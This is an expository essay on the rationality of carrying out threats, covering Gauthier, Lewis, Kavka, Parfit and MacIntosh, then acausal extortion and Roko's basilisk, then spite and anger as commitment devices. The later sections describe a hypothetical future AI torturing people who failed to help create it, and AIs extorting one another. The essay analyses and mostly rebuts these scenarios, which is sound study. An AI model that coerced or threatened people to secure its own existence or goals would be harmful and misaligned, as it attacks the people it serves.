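In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) responded to an objector who reasons this way and who, he suggested, might be Parfit. Gauthier accepted that the position was consistent but complained that it made rationality self-defeating, since an agent would have to find a way around its own reasoning to get what it wanted. He thought we should prefer another account of rationality if it avoided this result.

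Gauthier used the toxin puzzle to make the objector's position look strange. Suppose you could collect the million by having yourself tied to a couch all night, with a tube in your mouth that would release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think this worth the discomfort. Gauthier argued that it must then be rational to make up your mind to drink, which would get you the same money without the night on the couch. The objector can agree that making up your mind would be best, if you could do it, and still deny that drinking would be rational. Gauthier took this to show what was wrong with the objector's view, since he thought it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

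The objector can reasonably reply that a theory of how to act isn't false merely because people would do better if they didn't follow it. If the billionaire paid a million dollars to anyone who believed that seven was an even number, believing it would be worthwhile, but seven would still be odd. Gauthier answered that acts have no independent standard comparable to truth for beliefs. On his view, an act is rational because a good way of deliberating supports it, and whether a way of deliberating is good depends on all the effects of using it, including any opportunities it opens up. Much of the disagreement between Gauthier and his critics depends on whether he was right about this.

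### Assurances and failed threats

Gauthier applied this account to threats in 1994. He now thought that it was rational to drink the toxin but usually irrational to carry out a failed threat, a conclusion he admitted was embarrassing.

He began with two farmers, in an example adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will ripen next week, and his neighbour's will ripen a week later. Each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. The neighbour will help next week only if he expects help in return. But the early farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and has no particular feelings for his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, he will have nothing to gain by returning the favour, so he will not return it if he judges each act by its consequences. His neighbour can foresee this, so each harvests alone.

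The early farmer is a poor liar, so he needs to give a sincere assurance, and he can do so only if he believes he will have sufficient reason to keep it. Gauthier denied that being rational stops the farmer from doing better. Rationality doesn't limit a person's abilities as a weak back does, because a rational person can do anything he would do if he had good enough reason. So if the farmer's way of weighing reasons leaves him worse off, he should suspect that he is weighing them wrongly.

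In Gauthier's second example, two farms share a lane, and their owners have always maintained the shared part together. The owner of the farther farm now proposes to stop helping, because he knows his neighbour needs the lane and would maintain it alone. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into ruin, which would be the worst outcome for both. Suppose the threat fails.

| What the agent does | Early farmer, after his neighbour has helped him | Owner of the nearer farm, after his threat has failed | Incumbent, after its threat has failed |
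|---|---|---|---|
| Commits himself and backs out | Best | Second best | 0 |
| Commits himself and keeps his word | Second best | Worst | −1 |
| Never commits himself | Worst | Second best | 0 |

In all three cases, backing out gives the best result once the other party has acted, so someone who considers only future results will always back out. Gauthier instead compared keeping one's word with never having committed oneself. The early farmer does better by giving an assurance and keeping it than by giving none, so the whole course of action was worth taking. The nearer owner can't justify carrying out his threat this way, because if he had never threatened, he would be maintaining the lane alone, which he prefers to having no lane.

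Gauthier turned this comparison into a rule. An agent should keep its commitment if it can expect to do at least as well by keeping it as it would have expected to do had it never committed itself. Otherwise, it should do whatever is now best.

He explains his choice of comparison with two smaller cases. In the first, someone promises to attend an unimportant meeting, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may break his word. In the second, someone offers $100 for an object worth that much to him, although the owner would have taken $50. He has also made a mistake, but paying leaves him no worse off than if he had made no offer, so he should pay. If buyers paid only when they thought they had made the best possible offer, sellers would have little reason to trust them.

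The toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A failed threat, in Schelling's sense of "threat", can't be expected to pass. Without the threat, the threatener would have given way, and carrying out the threat is by definition worse for him than giving way. Carrying it out can leave him better off only if he misjudged one of the costs. Carrying out an isolated threat is therefore irrational. A rational agent that knows this cannot sincerely make such a threat, so the incumbent must forgo the 1.7.

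The rule also prevents some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, joint harvesting has a 0.8 probability of being worth 8 to the early farmer, and is otherwise worth 0. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to him. If he assures his neighbour of help whatever happens, he can expect 0.8 × 8, or 6.4. But if he is unlucky, he will end up worse off than if he had said nothing, so the rule allows him to promise only that he will help if he is lucky. Help is worth 10 to his neighbour, so this conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8. The neighbour can get 9 by working alone and therefore declines, which leaves both with less than they could have expected from an unconditional promise.

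Gauthier's earlier view would have solved this problem, because its only test was whether making the commitment was a good bet. He later rejected that view, arguing that a threatener learns something new when the threat fails. The incumbent believed that forming the intention to fight was its best course. Once the threat has failed, it knows that the intention did it no good, and if it still fights, it is ignoring what it has learned. The early farmer learns no such thing when his neighbour turns up to help.

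A defender of the 1984 view can reply that the incumbent always knew one threat in ten would fail, and has learned only that it was unlucky. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, observes that someone who deliberates in the 1984 way would abandon the threat only if they discovered that it could never have reduced the danger. He finds it hard to choose between the two views on intuition alone. The later view resembles a rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, while the earlier one resembles a rule of doing best on average. An incumbent that follows Gauthier's more cautious later view gives up an expected gain of 1.7 to avoid a loss of at most 1.

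### Policies and apocalyptic threats

Gauthier made an exception for threats that belong to a policy. A firm might make it a rule to retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices. In a particular case, retaliating may cost more than it brings in, even counting the effect on the firm's reputation. But the firm should compare its position with the one it would be in if it had never adopted the policy. If the policy has left it better off overall, or the firm can expect it to, retaliating is rational.

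Suppose the incumbent has markets in 20 towns and a policy of fighting every entrant, which keeps 18 of them out. It earns 2 in each of those 18 towns and loses 1 in each of the other two, for a total of 34. Without the policy it would get 0, so it should fight both of the entrants that come in. The policy would be worth keeping even if only seven stayed out, since it would earn 14 and lose 13, but not if only six did.

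This conclusion goes beyond the reputation argument, which gives an ordinary incumbent no reason to fight the last entrant. Gauthier's incumbent fights even the last entrant, as long as the policy as a whole has been profitable. An opponent will object that the incumbent has already earned its profits in the other towns and can keep them if it relents. Gauthier can reply, as in the harvest case, that an incumbent planning to relent could not sincerely have adopted the policy.

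His exception leaves it unclear what counts as one policy. An incumbent with a single market may have spent years threatening suppliers, landlords and former employees, with good results. If all of this is one policy of making threats, the incumbent should fight its only entrant, but if its policy covers only entrants, it should give way, even though the payoffs in the market are the same in both cases.

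Some threats can't belong to any rational policy. Gauthier called a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the threatener. Suppose that fighting costs the incumbent 100 and that its threats fail one time in a hundred. In a single market, the threat is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98 on average, so a firm that could bind itself by contract to fight should do so. But a single fight would cost more than the firm could earn by deterring entrants in the other 19 towns, which is at most 38. Fighting would leave it worse off than if it had never threatened anyone, so Gauthier held that it should not fight. Because the firm can foresee this, it cannot sincerely make the threat, however unlikely failure is.

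That rules out the kind of threat that started the debate, in which a country threatens to destroy itself or the world in retaliation. Gauthier acknowledged that rational deterrence had limits he had missed. He also accepted that a rational agent might suffer a catastrophe because it could not sincerely make the one threat that would have prevented it. To that extent, his own account has the fault he had found in his objector's. He thought no account could avoid this fault completely, because what looks best before a threat has failed may not look best afterwards.

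He then suggested that a policy of making threats might be worthwhile only against people who are less than fully rational, since a rational target might adopt a policy of resisting threats. If everyone were fully rational, it might never be rational to threaten anyone.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh argues that all these answers are mistaken in assuming that the incumbent wants the same things before and after entry. He agrees with the traditional view that an agent should always do what best serves the preferences it has when it acts. But he thinks the best way to serve a preference is sometimes to replace it. A nation that wants to minimize harm, and can prevent an attack only by intending to retaliate, should come to prefer retaliating if it is attacked and minimizing harm otherwise. It can then sincerely intend to retaliate, and if it is attacked, it will want to retaliate more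 than do anything else.

In the entry game, the incumbent would change its payoff for fighting from −1 to, say, 1, and leave the payoff for giving way at 0. By backward induction, it will then fight, so most entrants stay out. Judged by its original payoffs, it still loses 1 if an entrant comes in anyway, so it should make the change only if the chance of that is below two thirds, as with signing a contract. After an entrant comes in, the incumbent has no reason to change its payoffs back, because that would stop it from doing what it now prefers. MacIntosh's solution therefore avoids Vorobej's objection.

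Lewis had considered a similar idea in a footnote to his paper. Muttering "I shall" doesn't create an intention, so the agent has to implant something in itself that will move it to act, and that sounds like a desire. But if the agent desires to retaliate, retaliating satisfies that desire, so perhaps it is rational after all. Lewis replied that if the new desire doesn't fit with the agent's other desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense. An incumbent that cared only about profit, apart from an implanted urge to fight entrants, would satisfy the urge by fighting but lose profit, the only other thing it wanted.

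MacIntosh answers that the agent must reorder all its preferences, not just add a desire, so that once someone has defied it, it prefers retaliating to anything else. Lewis's objection then no longer applies, because retaliation no longer conflicts with anything the agent prefers. But this is a drastic change, since the nation that began by wanting to spare everyone now wants, in certain circumstances, to kill people for no further purpose. Kavka would call this self-corruption. MacIntosh denies that the new preference is morally monstrous, given why the agent acquired it, but says that showing this would take at least another paper.

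Satisfying a desire by getting rid of it may also seem odd. MacIntosh imagines someone who will give you a thing you badly want only if you come to badly want not to have it. If your desire changes, you will get the thing but won't enjoy it. He replies that people often want outcomes they won't be there to enjoy, as when they leave money to their families, and that what matters is whether the outcome comes about. If the incumbent's owners come to love fighting, they are more likely to get what they originally wanted, which was to have the market to themselves.

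In his later paper, MacIntosh claims that a fully rational agent wouldn't need a drug or a hypnotist to change its preferences. They would change by themselves when the change was useful, just as its beliefs change when it gets new evidence. This is the most doubtful part of his theory. Kavka's puzzle depends on most people being unable to make themselves want to be ill for a day, even for a million dollars, and MacIntosh has to say that these people are not fully rational. The comparison with beliefs also gives little support to the idea that desires should respond to their own usefulness, because beliefs respond to evidence that they are true, not to the advantages of holding them. The comparison is more persuasive for someone who thinks, as Hume did, that no desire is mistaken in itself, because usefulness is then the only standard a desire can meet.

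MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's later theory contradicts itself. Suppose the incumbent could pay a hypnotist to give it the preferences it needs. Refusing would leave it worse off, so by Gauthier's standard it should accept. But accepting would produce an intention that the theory forbids, so it should also refuse. This argument is convincing only if forbidding an intention means forbidding every step that leads to it. Parfit and Lewis would deny that, and can say that the incumbent should pay the hypnotist and that what it does afterwards is a separate question.

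### Where the answers differ

The table shows what each philosopher would advise the incumbent to do in the original case, with one entrant, a fight that costs 1, and a threat that fails one time in ten.

| | Before the entrant decides | If the entrant comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier in 1984 | Intend to fight | Fight |
| Lewis | Intend to fight | Give way |
| Kavka | Become less rational if necessary, so as to intend to fight | Give way |
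| Parfit | Take the drug | Give way, though the drug may prevent it |
| Gauthier in 1994 | Don't intend to fight, unless as part of a policy that pays overall | Give way, with the same exception |
| MacIntosh | Come to prefer fighting an entrant to giving way | Fight |

Most of these incumbents would behave alike. All except the one that follows Gauthier's later advice would try to acquire a real intention to fight. Most entrants would stay out of their markets, and the incumbents whose intention held would fight the few that came in.

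These accounts differ on what the incumbent would do if, after the entrant had come in, someone offered it a free pill that removed its intention to fight and restored its original preferences. Lewis would tell the incumbent to take the pill, since it gets 0 without the intention and −1 with it. Kavka and Parfit would too, as would anyone applying causal decision theory. In 1984 Gauthier would have told it to refuse, because it had allowed for this situation when it made up its mind. MacIntosh's incumbent would refuse because it now wants the fight. An incumbent following Gauthier's later advice would have no intention to remove.

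If the entrant knows in advance that the incumbent will be offered such a pill, it will expect an incumbent that follows Lewis's advice to take it, and the threat won't deter the entrant. The incumbent can therefore benefit from intending to carry out its threat only if, when the time comes, it is unlikely to do what Lewis thinks it should.

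## Threats by a later agent against an earlier one

Suppose the punisher does not yet exist when the target chooses. It has never spoken to the target, it could not have signed a contract or formed an intention before the choice, and nobody who might offend in future will learn what it does. Neither reputation nor commitment gives such an agent a reason to punish. Unless it enjoys punishing, the only reply left to the cost argument is that it should follow the policy that would have been best before it existed.

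People sometimes respond to punishers who don't exist yet. An official in a failing dictatorship may refuse to sign a death warrant because he expects the next government to put officials on trial, although that government has no members and has announced nothing. But a new government has its own officials to deter, which may make the trials worthwhile. It is much harder to see how punishing could be worthwhile if there were nobody left to deter.

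### Alice and Bob

An account of the problem on LessWrong, a community blog whose members often discuss decision theory, uses two agents called Alice and Bob. Bob is a program that will run after Alice has chosen whether to leave him a large sum of money. If she leaves it, he will do things she likes, and if she doesn't, he will do things she dislikes. Alice knows his source code exactly, so she knows how he will act before he exists. If she is also certain that he will exist, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money, although he has never asked for it.

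Suppose the money is worth 2 to Bob and punishing Alice costs him 1, as in the entry game. (This ignores the reward for paying, which is a promise rather than a threat.) If Bob finds that she left nothing, he gets −1 by punishing her and 0 by relenting. Under causal decision theory he relents, because nothing he does now can cause her to have left the money. Alice can also see this in his code, so she keeps the money.

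A causal Bob would not turn himself into a punisher either. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a program that follows causal decision theory is about to play against a copy of itself. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself so that it will cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and they will get 2 each. If it has not done so by the time it is copied, it would leave itself alone, because it now treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Both then defect and get 1.

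Soares and Fallenstein argue that, in general, such a program would change itself to do well in problems of this kind that begin after the change, but not in those that began earlier. Bob's problem began when Alice read his code, so he has no reason to make himself a committed punisher to influence her, though he might do so to influence people who will study him later.

### What a punishing Bob would have to believe

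Bob has to depart from causal decision theory in two ways before he will punish Alice.

Bob has to regard himself as deciding what his reasoning concludes wherever that reasoning takes place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, based his timeless decision theory on this idea. Two identical programs given the same problem produce the same answer, so a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and should cooperate. If Alice predicts what Bob will do by following his code, she in effect goes through his reasoning before he does. If that reasoning leads him to relent, she will have predicted that he relents.

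The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, programmers can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether their program will cooperate. If they cooperate when they expect it to cooperate and defect otherwise, the program's average payoff is 1.8 if it cooperates and 1.2 if it defects. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the accuracy is above 75 per cent.

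Bob also has to choose by policy. Even after he finds that Alice left nothing, he has to follow the rule that would have been best in advance. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to an agent acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was really in a situation or only in someone's prediction of it. The cryptographer Wei Dai combined both ideas in updateless decision theory.

Bob needs both ideas to have a reason to punish. If he compared policies only by their causal effects, he would reject punishing, because no policy he adopts now can affect what Alice did. If he believed his choice determined Alice's prediction but took it as given that she hadn't paid, he would have nothing to gain by punishing. LessWrong describes both a timeless Bob and an updateless Bob as agents that might punish, but only the updateless theory clearly requires Bob to set aside what he has learned about Alice.

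Both theories are unfinished. They require Bob to work out what would have been true if his own program had given a different answer, and in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory general method for doing this. Claims about what an updateless agent would do to someone in its past therefore rest on informal reasoning about simple cases.

### How well Alice has to predict Bob

Even an updateless Bob will punish only if punishing is the better policy. Suppose that an Alice who does not track Bob's policy never helps him, and let *p* be the chance that she both predicts his policy correctly and is moved by it. If his policy is to punish her for leaving nothing, he gets *g* with probability *p* and otherwise pays *c*. His average payoff is

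*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

compared with 0 if his policy is to relent. Punishing is the better policy only if *p* is more than *c*/(*g* + *c*), which is 1/3 when *g* is 2 and *c* is 1. The incumbent in the entry game faced the same threshold when it considered a threat it could not take back. Here Alice's prediction does the work that a contract did there.

If *p* is 0.1, the policy loses 0.7 on average, and if *p* is 0.01, it loses 0.97, which is nearly the full loss from punishing every time.

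Alice has to care about the threat as well as predict Bob correctly. If she has an even chance of predicting him and, when she does, an even chance of paying, then *p* is only 1/4 and the policy loses 0.25. She may reasonably doubt that he will exist. If she puts the chance at one in ten, paying makes sense only if the punishment would be more than ten times as bad for her as losing the money.

So far, a Bob who relents gets nothing. But Alice might be frightened into paying a Bob who would never have hurt her. Let *s* be the chance that she pays if Bob's policy is to punish, and *t* the chance that she pays if it is to relent. Punishing is then the better policy only if

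(*s* − *t*)*g* > (1 − *s*)*c*.

What Bob gains from a policy of punishing depends on the difference between *s* and *t*. If Alice is 90 per cent likely to pay in either case, a punishing Bob averages 1.7 and a harmless one averages 1.8. The more easily she takes fright at harmless Bobs, the more reliably she has to pay punishing ones:

| Chance that Alice pays a harmless Bob | Punishing is the better policy if the chance that she pays a punishing Bob is above |
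|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 87% |

If she always acts on her prediction, and is as likely to mistake a harmless Bob for a punisher as the reverse, she has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if she guessed.

Bob can do better by choosing whom to punish. Suppose a thousand people could have left him money, but only one of them could predict him and would be moved by the threat. If his policy is to punish everyone who left nothing, he gains 2 and loses 999 by punishing the others. If the policy covers only people able to predict him, he gains 2 and never has to punish anyone. An updateless Bob would therefore leave alone anyone who had never thought about him. Oddly, this means a person could be safe from such a threat simply by not knowing about it.

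Even a causal Bob might punish if Alice's prediction were so detailed that he could wonder whhe was the real Bob or only her prediction of him. If he were the prediction, deciding to punish would cause her to leave the real Bob the money. Suppose he cares about the real Bob's payoff and thinks the chance that he is the prediction is *r*. On average, he gains 2*r* by deciding to punish and loses 1 − *r*, so he should do it if *r* is more than 1/3. But nobody's passing thought about a future program is detailed enough for the program to mistake itself for that thought.

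### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky had proposed that a very powerful AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", his term for acting on human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko suggested that such an AI, if it also reasoned in the timeless way, might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would have led people to give more, making a good outcome more likely. The AI would particularly target those who had thought about this argument, because they were better able to predict what it would do.

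According to LessWrong, the idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

In Bob's terms, Roko was describing a case in which *g* is enormous, because the survival of humanity might depend on the donations. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought it was exactly the kind of injustice a utilitarian would commit. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that an AI with humane values would not torture people.

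Rob Bensinger's post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) points out that Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI of this kind, though many later retellings have him urging people to give money to its builders. When another user remarked that threats of torture were more likely to produce a mob with pitchforks than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Bensinger adds that other users promptly rejected Roko's argument, and that the sites that described it as a fundraising device never cited anyone who had used it that way.

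Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. He later said he had never thought Roko was right, but had worried that some variant of the idea might be harmful and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. The ban attracted far more attention than the post had, and led outsiders to assume that the site's users believed the argument. LessWrong had lifted the ban by the time Bensinger wrote.

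### Yudkowsky's reply

The commenters' main objection was the cost argument that, once the AI exists, torturing people for their past decisions would waste resources without advancing its plans.

In a 2014 Reddit discussion, which LessWrong quotes at length, Yudkowsky said "the most blatant obstacle" to Roko's scenario is that the later agent has no reason to punish the earlier one, and that causal decision theory makes this argument precise. He thought the argument was incomplete, because the same reasoning tells two rational players to defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other has done. Many philosophers and decision theorists think something is wrong with that conclusion, and Yudkowsky pointed out that most of their objections also count against the claim that a later agent could never have reason to punish an earlier one.

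He was right that someone who would cooperate with an exact copy can't dismiss Bob just by saying that the past is past. But two players who could each get 2 by cooperating both want to be predictable, and will go to some trouble to understand each other. Alice gains nothing by understanding Bob, because doing so can only give him a reason to hurt her. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would make the effort, even if a human could.

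He then described two further obstacles. A would-be punisher would most like Alice to believe in the punishment and pay, and then not to have to carry it out. Every threatener has this incentive to bluff, but the incumbent in the entry game can show the entrant a signed contract, while Bob can't show Alice anything. She can only rely on her own understanding of him to detect a bluff, and if she doesn't understand him well enough to tell a punishing Bob from a bluffing one, *s* equals *t* and he does better to bluff.

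The other obstacle is that nobody understands any future AI as well as Alice understands Bob in the example. Alice has read Bob's code, but people in 2010 could not read the code of an AI that nobody had written yet. Yudkowsky wrote that no one on Earth, including himself, had the knowledge needed to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they were trying to.

Yudkowsky said that there were other obstacles, which he would not discuss in case his reasoning had a flaw that somebody could exploit. An argument that nobody else can examine carries little weight, but his case doesn't need any more of them. If Alice would have done the same whether or not Bob was going to punish her, then punishing her is a pure loss under updateless decision theory as well as under causal decision theory. (He also thought that a well-designed Alice would refuse to pay, which is a separate question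 about the target.)

### Later arguments that the replies are inconclusive

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023) because about once a month a new user arrived at the site frightened by this idea. Acausal extortion is extortion without any causal contact between the two parties. Raemon repeated Yudkowsky's reply and added that vaguely imagining an AI does not count as modelling it in the relevant sense. He said he would want at least a planet-sized brain to strike a specific bargain with an AI by simulating it.

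He also reported that Andrew Critch thinks agents who never meet would deal with each other mostly through short proofs about what the other would agree to. Such proofs take much less computation than simulations, which would make computation less of an obstacle. But Alice would still need a true description of Bob to prove anything about him, and she can't get one just by using a method that takes less computation.

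A reader of Raemon's post asked why the AI couldn't reason that torture makes people slightly more likely to cooperate, and that even a slight increase might justify the resources if the AI cares a great deal about existing. The arithmetic is sound, since if punishing uses a millionth of what the help is worth, raising the chance of help by a little over one in a million is enough. But the people whose help the AI needed lived before any torture took place, so they could respond only to their own ideas about it. However few resources the torture used, it made them more likely to help only if their ideas would have been different had the AI been going to relent.

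Another reader agreed that such extortion probably fails between humans and AIs, but worried about what would happen once AIs could deal with one another. Yudkowsky's reply does not rule this out. He accepted that two AIs with strong enough knowledge of each other might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and an AI that could check another's policy that closely could also be open to its threats. People are safe from Bob because they know so little about him, and an Alice who could read his code would not have that protection.

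*Is acausal extortion possible?* tries to avoid the problem of knowledge by making the punisher less intelligent. A person might be able to model an alien of ordinary intelligence, even though a superintelligent AI may be too complicated. In the paper's example, an alien somewhere out of reach has an obedient AI. The alien watches a simulation of you and resolves to have the AI torture many copies of you unless you do what the alien wants. Since you can't be sure that you aren't one of the copies, you have a reason to obey.

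One commenter replied that predicting an alien could be easier and still be hard, since people know nothing about aliens and can't reliably predict even other humans. Another repeatedly pointed out that the target doesn't know what the alien wants. The writer answered that this made things worse, because there might be aliens with every possible demand, and you would then be punished whatever you did.

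That answer leaves out why the alien was supposed to punish. It gains only if the target does what it wants. Suppose there are four equally likely demands, and a frightened target obeys one at random. On Bob's figures, each punisher gains 2 one time in four and loses 1 the other three times, for an average loss of 0.25. With thousands of possible demands, it would nearly always lose 1 and gain nothing. There could still be aliens that torture people regardless of what they do, but obeying wouldn't help against them, and they would not be making a threat.

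*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026) is the fullest attempt to reopen the question. It replaces the humane AI of Roko's version with one that just wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. According to the post, LessWrong's users agree that this kind of extortion doesn't work on humans, but their reasons seem inconclusive. The writer answers the objection about resources by suggesting that the AI could carry out the punishment in only a small, randomly chosen share of the worlds where it exists. Like the incumbent's weighted coin, this would reduce the resources the policy requires, but no such reduction helps the AI if people can't tell whether the policy is in force.

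The post also suggests that people may not need to know much about the AI. The AI and its potential creators might both consider the same short argument about whether punishing would benefit the AI. If the answer is yes, people who follow the argument will expect punishment, so they will help. That makes punishing worthwhile, which confirms the answer. The writer concedes that "no" might confirm itself in the same way. If both answers are stable, the argument doesn't show which one a future AI would reach. Similarly, an endless line of entrants could either come in or stay out.

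A commenter on the post suggested writing a computer program for an agent that reasons its way into believing it is open to this kind of blackmail, then checking whether each step is valid. The commenter doubted that it could ever be rational to punish a copy of someone from the past because the original had imagined the punishment. The commenter also objected to the writer's view that a sufficiently painful torture matters more than anything else, on the grounds that a possible harm must be both likely enough and bad enough before it should outweigh everything else a person cares about.

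Such a program would probably expose a gap in the argument. With a short piece of reasoning, Alice can work out what Bob will do if he reasons in exactly that way, but not whether the Bob who eventually exists will reason that way. If he reasons differently and relents, she will have had the same thoughts and made the same choice as if he had punished her, so punishing her would have gained him nothing.

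## The view that spite or anger can make punishing worth its cost

If Bob simply wanted Alice to suffer, he would need no special theory of choice to punish her. Causal decision theory would tell him to do it if her suffering was worth more to him than the 1 he spends. The same is true of an incumbent that hates its rival.

Under standard accounts of rational choice, wanting to harm someone out of spite or anger is not in itself irrational. As the economist Robert Frank describes the textbook position, a person's tastes are her own business, and rationality requires only that she pursue them efficiently. Someone who gladly spends $10 to cost an enemy $50 is irrational only if she could have done the same damage for less.

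### The spite weight

Suppose an agent counts each unit the target loses as a gain of *s* units to itself. If punishing costs the agent *c* and makes the target lose *d* (not the discount factor here), it is rational to punish when *sd* is more than *c*, that is, when *s* is more than *c*/*d*.

This applies to the entry game only if we read the payoffs as profits, leaving out any pleasure the incumbent takes in fighting.

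| Punishment | Cost to the punisher | Loss to the target | Spite weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting in the entry game | 1 | 1 | above 1 |
| A punishment that costs 1 and removes 3 | 1 | 3 | above 1/3 |
| Refusing $3 after the other player has taken $17 | 3 | 17 | above 0.18 |

A price war therefore takes unusual malice, since the incumbent must care more about the entrant's losses than about its own. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, rules this out by assumption. He gives each player a weight on other people's payoffs, negative for spiteful players, and keeps it between −1 and 1 so that nobody cares more about others than about himself. The spite his model allows could easily lead someone to refuse the $3, but it would not make the incumbent fight.

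The comparison in "This will hurt you more than it hurts me" matters to an agent that has nothing to gain except the target's loss, although Schelling rejected it as a general test. If the agent's spite weight is 1, it should punish whenever the target would lose more than it would, but if the weight is 1/2, the target has to lose more than twice as much.

Spite can also make fighting worthwhile when reputation alone is not quite enough. If entrants keep coming but the incumbent has a discount factor of only 0.2, the later markets are worth 0.5 to it now. A fight costs 1, so it should fight if its spite weight is above 0.5. Frank thought anger often provides this extra motive. According to *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), he argued that people give too much weight to immediate costs, and that anger pushes them into punishments that will benefit them later.

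### Plain spite and anger

A purely spiteful agent wants the target to suffer a loss regardless of what the target has done, whereas an angry agent wants this because of an offence. Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, calls stable goodwill or ill will towards particular people "affections" and responses to friendly or unfriendly acts "passions".

Plain spite can fail to deter. Suppose the incumbent has a spite weight of 1.2 towards the entrant, whatever the entrant does. It will fight if the entrant comes in, so the entrant stays out, but only because the incumbent has no way to hurt it there. Now suppose the incumbent can also attack the entrant's existing business in another town, again at a cost of 1 to each firm, but can afford only one campaign. The entrant ends up with −1 if it stays out and −1/2 if it comes in and has to fight, so it should come in. Even if entry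 always led to a fight, the entrant would have reason to stay out only if the chance of being attacked anyway was below one half.

Many threats work only when paired with a promise to leave a rival alone if it complies. A spiteful incumbent can't credibly make that promise, but an angry one can if its spite weight is 1.2 after entry and zero otherwise.

Some psychologists think anger evolved to bargain for better treatment. PsyPost's *New psychology research shows that hatred is not just intense anger* describes their idea of a welfare tradeoff ratio, which is how much one person values another's well-being relative to his own. On this account, when a partner's ratio is too low, the angry person threatens him with harm or the loss of benefits until he raises it and behaves better. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) found both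 a fair-minded group and a spiteful one among people who refuse unfair offers in experiments.

Ill will can also depend on what an act reveals about the person who did it. In Levine's model, the weight that player *i* puts on player *j*'s payoff is

(*aᵢ* + *λaⱼ*)/(1 + *λ*),

where *aᵢ* is *i*'s own attitude to others, *aⱼ* is the attitude he believes *j* to have, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the second matters. Suppose *i* is indifferent to other people, so *aᵢ* is 0, but a greedy demand convinces him that *aⱼ* is −0.9. If *λ* is 0.5, his weight on *j*'s payoff is −0.3. He bears no general malice, yet he would refuse the $3.

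### Anger and expectations

Other models tie anger to disappointment. In *Threats and Anger*, Battigalli (2020) traces anger to the frustration of not getting what one expected. *Frustration, Aggression, and Anger in Leader-Follower* measures this frustration against the payoff a player expected at the start.

Suppose that in the game Dufwenberg and colleagues studied, each dollar of disappointment adds 0.02 to the second player's spite weight. If he counted on $13 and can get only $3, his $10 of disappointment gives him a spite weight of 0.2, just enough to make him refuse. If he expected $8 on average, the weight is 0.1, and he takes the $3.

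Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. If the first player knows that the second is counting on $13, he will leave him $13. If he knows that the second expects only $3, he will safely take the $17. When the second player announces that he will refuse $3, both players may come to expect that he will get $13, and he will be angrier if he doesn't. Dufwenberg and colleagues argue that a threat can thus create the commitment that makes it credible. In their experiment, threats changed what players expected, deterred some of them from taking the larger sum, and made costly punishment more common.

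Anger of this kind is less help to a threatener who expects defiance. For example, an incumbent that has given way to rivals for years isn't disappointed when another one challenges it.

### Hirshleifer and Frank on anger as a guarantee

In 1987 the economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* that emotions can guarantee threats and promises that self-interest alone would lead a person to break. Frank developed a similar theory in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* says Frank's book opens with a massacre from the feud between two American families, the Hatfields and the McCoys. The killers gained nothing from it, but people have a reason not to wrong a man who will take revenge no matter how much it harms him.

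Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, trace this theory to the game theory of credible threats. Like Schelling's contract, anger commits a person to carrying out a threat, but it doesn't need a court to enforce it or depend on a third party who might waive the penalty.

An angry incumbent may still accept a bribe. With a spite weight of 1.2, fighting is worth only 0.2 more to it than giving way. Suppose the entrant comes in and offers 0.1 to settle. The incumbent gains the 0.1, plus another 0.12 from seeing the entrant lose it, so it accepts. The entrant keeps 0.4 of its profit, and the anger has not deterred it. In general, the smallest payment the incumbent will accept is (*s* − 1)/(*s* + 1), which equals the entrant's whole profit of 0.5 only when *s* reaches 3. If offenders can pay compensation, anger must be much stronger to deter them, or of a kind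 that money doesn't satisfy.

To punish, an angry person also needs something left to withhold or destroy. Hirshleifer discusses King Lear as a case in which benevolence fails to secure cooperation. Anger fails too, because Lear gives away his kingdom before he learns how his daughters will treat him, and then has no way to hurt them.

### Telling real anger from a good imitation

An emotion deters only people who know about it. Frank argued that emotions are hard to fake, so a scowl or a blush is good evidence of what someone will do. Collins is less confident, because faking seems easy and many psychopaths appear trustworthy.

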